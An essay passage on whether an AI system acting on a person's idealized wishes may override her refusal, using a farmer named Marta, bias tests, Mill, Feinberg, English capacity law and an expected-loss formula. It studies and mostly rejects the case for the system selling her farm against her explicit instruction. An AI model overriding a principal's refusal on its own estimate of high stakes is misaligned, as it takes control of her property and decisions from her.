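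The facts Marta receives should include some that count against idealization, such as how far its results depend on the order in which a person learns things. Otherwise the test could only weaken her refusal. It would also help to include a bad argument, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck included bad rules. If Marta changed her mind on hearing that most of her neighbours had already signed up, the tester should give less weight to her changing it again after reading the farm's accounts.

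To test her fear, the system might order feed for a month as an idealized Marta would, and let her cancel any order. Marta would write down beforehand what she expected to go wrong. If she predicted that it would buy things she hated and it never did, she would have reason to worry less about feed. She would have much less reason to relax about a sale, which she couldn't cancel. A series of small steps can also lead someone to accept the tenth only because it resembles the ninth. Marta could guard against this by deciding at the start where the trial must end.

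If Marta refuses because she distrusts the system, the relevant test is its record of performance. Before she reads a long report or takes a course in farm management, the system could seal 40 predictions about what she will think afterwards, and someone with no stake in the sale could open them later. If it gets 34 right and her sister, predicting the same things, gets 26, Marta would have some reason to trust its model of how she responds to new information. This test could not establish whether the system can predict what she would think after fifty years of reflection, because nobody can check that prediction. If she says that no record or safeguard could satisfy her, distrust is probably not her real reason for refusing.

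Attachment may survive all of this. Marta might be keeping the farm partly because she thinks her father wanted her to, and then find a letter in which he urged her to sell. If she stopped caring about the farm, her attachment would have rested on a mistake. If she cared as much as before, we would learn that the farm mattered to her for its own sake. Someone could still disagree with her priorities, but they would have no evidence that those priorities were biased.

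### A modest idealization

These tests aren't neutral, and in effect they idealize Marta slightly. Anyone who gives her facts assumes that informed answers deserve more weight, and anyone who points out a conflict assumes that she ought to be consistent. Allais would have rejected at least one rule that Savage regarded as a requirement of consistency. Whoever designs the tests also decides which facts to mention and which stories to compare.

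However, they do this to Marta herself. She reads the accounts, hears the arguments and can reject both. If she changes her mind, she can say what changed it, and she then lives with her own decision. None of these checks apply to a model of Marta after fifty years of reflection, so accepting the modest version doesn't commit anyone to the ambitious one.

Marta could also refuse the tests, perhaps because she has a harvest to bring in. We would then be uncertain about why she refuses idealization, but that uncertainty wouldn't be evidence that she is biased.

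### From a biased refusal to an overruled one

Suppose Marta gives conflicting answers to the tests, admits that habit explains them, and still says no. We would have good evidence of bias, but we would need a further argument before letting the system sell the farm.

John Stuart Mill describes a case in *On Liberty* (1859) where ignorance seems to justify interference. A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill says people should just warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

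Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986) under the name "soft paternalism". On this view, the state may stop someone from harming himself only if his conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or if the state has to step in briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. Once the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, the official must let him.

If Marta ordered an immediate sale after one terrible morning, a soft paternalist could let the system wait a day and ask her again. Her refusal, however, leaves the farm as it is, so there is no dangerous act to interrupt. Selling the farm would not be a brief intervention, and it would not be a way of finding out what she wants. Under soft paternalism, the system may therefore tell her about a coming bankruptcy, and perhaps insist that she hear it, but it may not sell the farm.

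If mild status quo bias made Marta's refusal non-voluntary, few decisions to keep a job, a house or a bank account would be voluntary, because the bias is so common. She may be pulled towards the familiar, but she knows what she is refusing and what will happen if she refuses, unlike someone who is unaware that a bridge is about to collapse.

### Irrational refusals in English law

English law applies a similar distinction to medical treatment. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman injured in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. She later became critically ill and could no longer speak for herself. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Donaldson said that an adult patient's right to choose exists whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

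The court nevertheless let the doctors give her blood. It found that her illness, her mother's influence and misleading reassurance about the alternatives had undermined her refusal, which in any case didn't cover the emergency that followed. So the judges asked whether the refusal was really hers and whether she had understood what it covered, rather than whether it was sensible.

Under section 1(4) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. Others may decide for her only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Strong fear can have this effect. In *Re MB* (1997), a woman agreed to a Caesarean but panicked each time she faced the needle, and the Court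 of Appeal held that her phobia had made her temporarily incapable of deciding. Marta's calm dislike of change would be far from enough to show that she lacked capacity.

The Act covers property as well as treatment, and it lets someone with capacity cancel a power of attorney, even if the attorney manages her money better than she does. That is perhaps the nearest legal parallel to "Do not act on that for me." The medical rule carries over less completely, partly because it rests on each person's special claim to control her own body. Governments tax property without asking each owner's consent, although a tax collector doesn't claim to be carrying out the taxpayer's own wishes.

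### When the error is expensive

The main counterargument is that more harmful mistakes deserve less deference. Few people would mind if a system respected a biased preference for an old brand of tea. But if Marta's bias would leave her penniless at 70, respecting it would look more like neglect. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that because people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, governments may sometimes force better ones on them, for example by banning cigarettes.

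We can state the argument more exactly. Let *p* be the probability that Marta's refusal is a mistake, *E* the loss from respecting it if it is, and *W* the loss from overruling it if it isn't. Overruling her has the better expected result when

*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W* ÷ (*E* + *W*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *E* is 50 and *W* is 100. The system would then need to be more than 67% sure that she was mistaken. If *E* rose to 300, it would need to be only more than 25% sure. Under this argument, a slight suspicion of bias is therefore enough to override a refusal whenever the stakes are large, and a system that acts on idealized wishes may often estimate that the stakes are large.

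The estimate depends on whose values we use to measure the losses. The idealized Marta would count keeping the farm as a great loss because strangers need the money more, but relying on her judgment assumes the authority that the present Marta denies. The present Marta counts losing the farm as the greater loss, and by her values *E* is large only if the refusal will prevent something she already wants, such as a secure old age. Conly's argument has the same limit, since she defends forcing people towards their own ends, not towards better ones. The needs of strangers might justify taking some of Marta's money, but they would justify it equally if she had no bias.

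Feinberg requires a choice to be more fully voluntary when the harm it risks is graver or harder to reverse. Lord Donaldson similarly said that more serious decisions require greater capacity. On this approach, a system that expected Marta to go bankrupt should make sure that she had read the accounts, understood them and had time to think. If she still refused after that, the size of the expected loss would give the system a reason to keep offering help, but not permission to sell.
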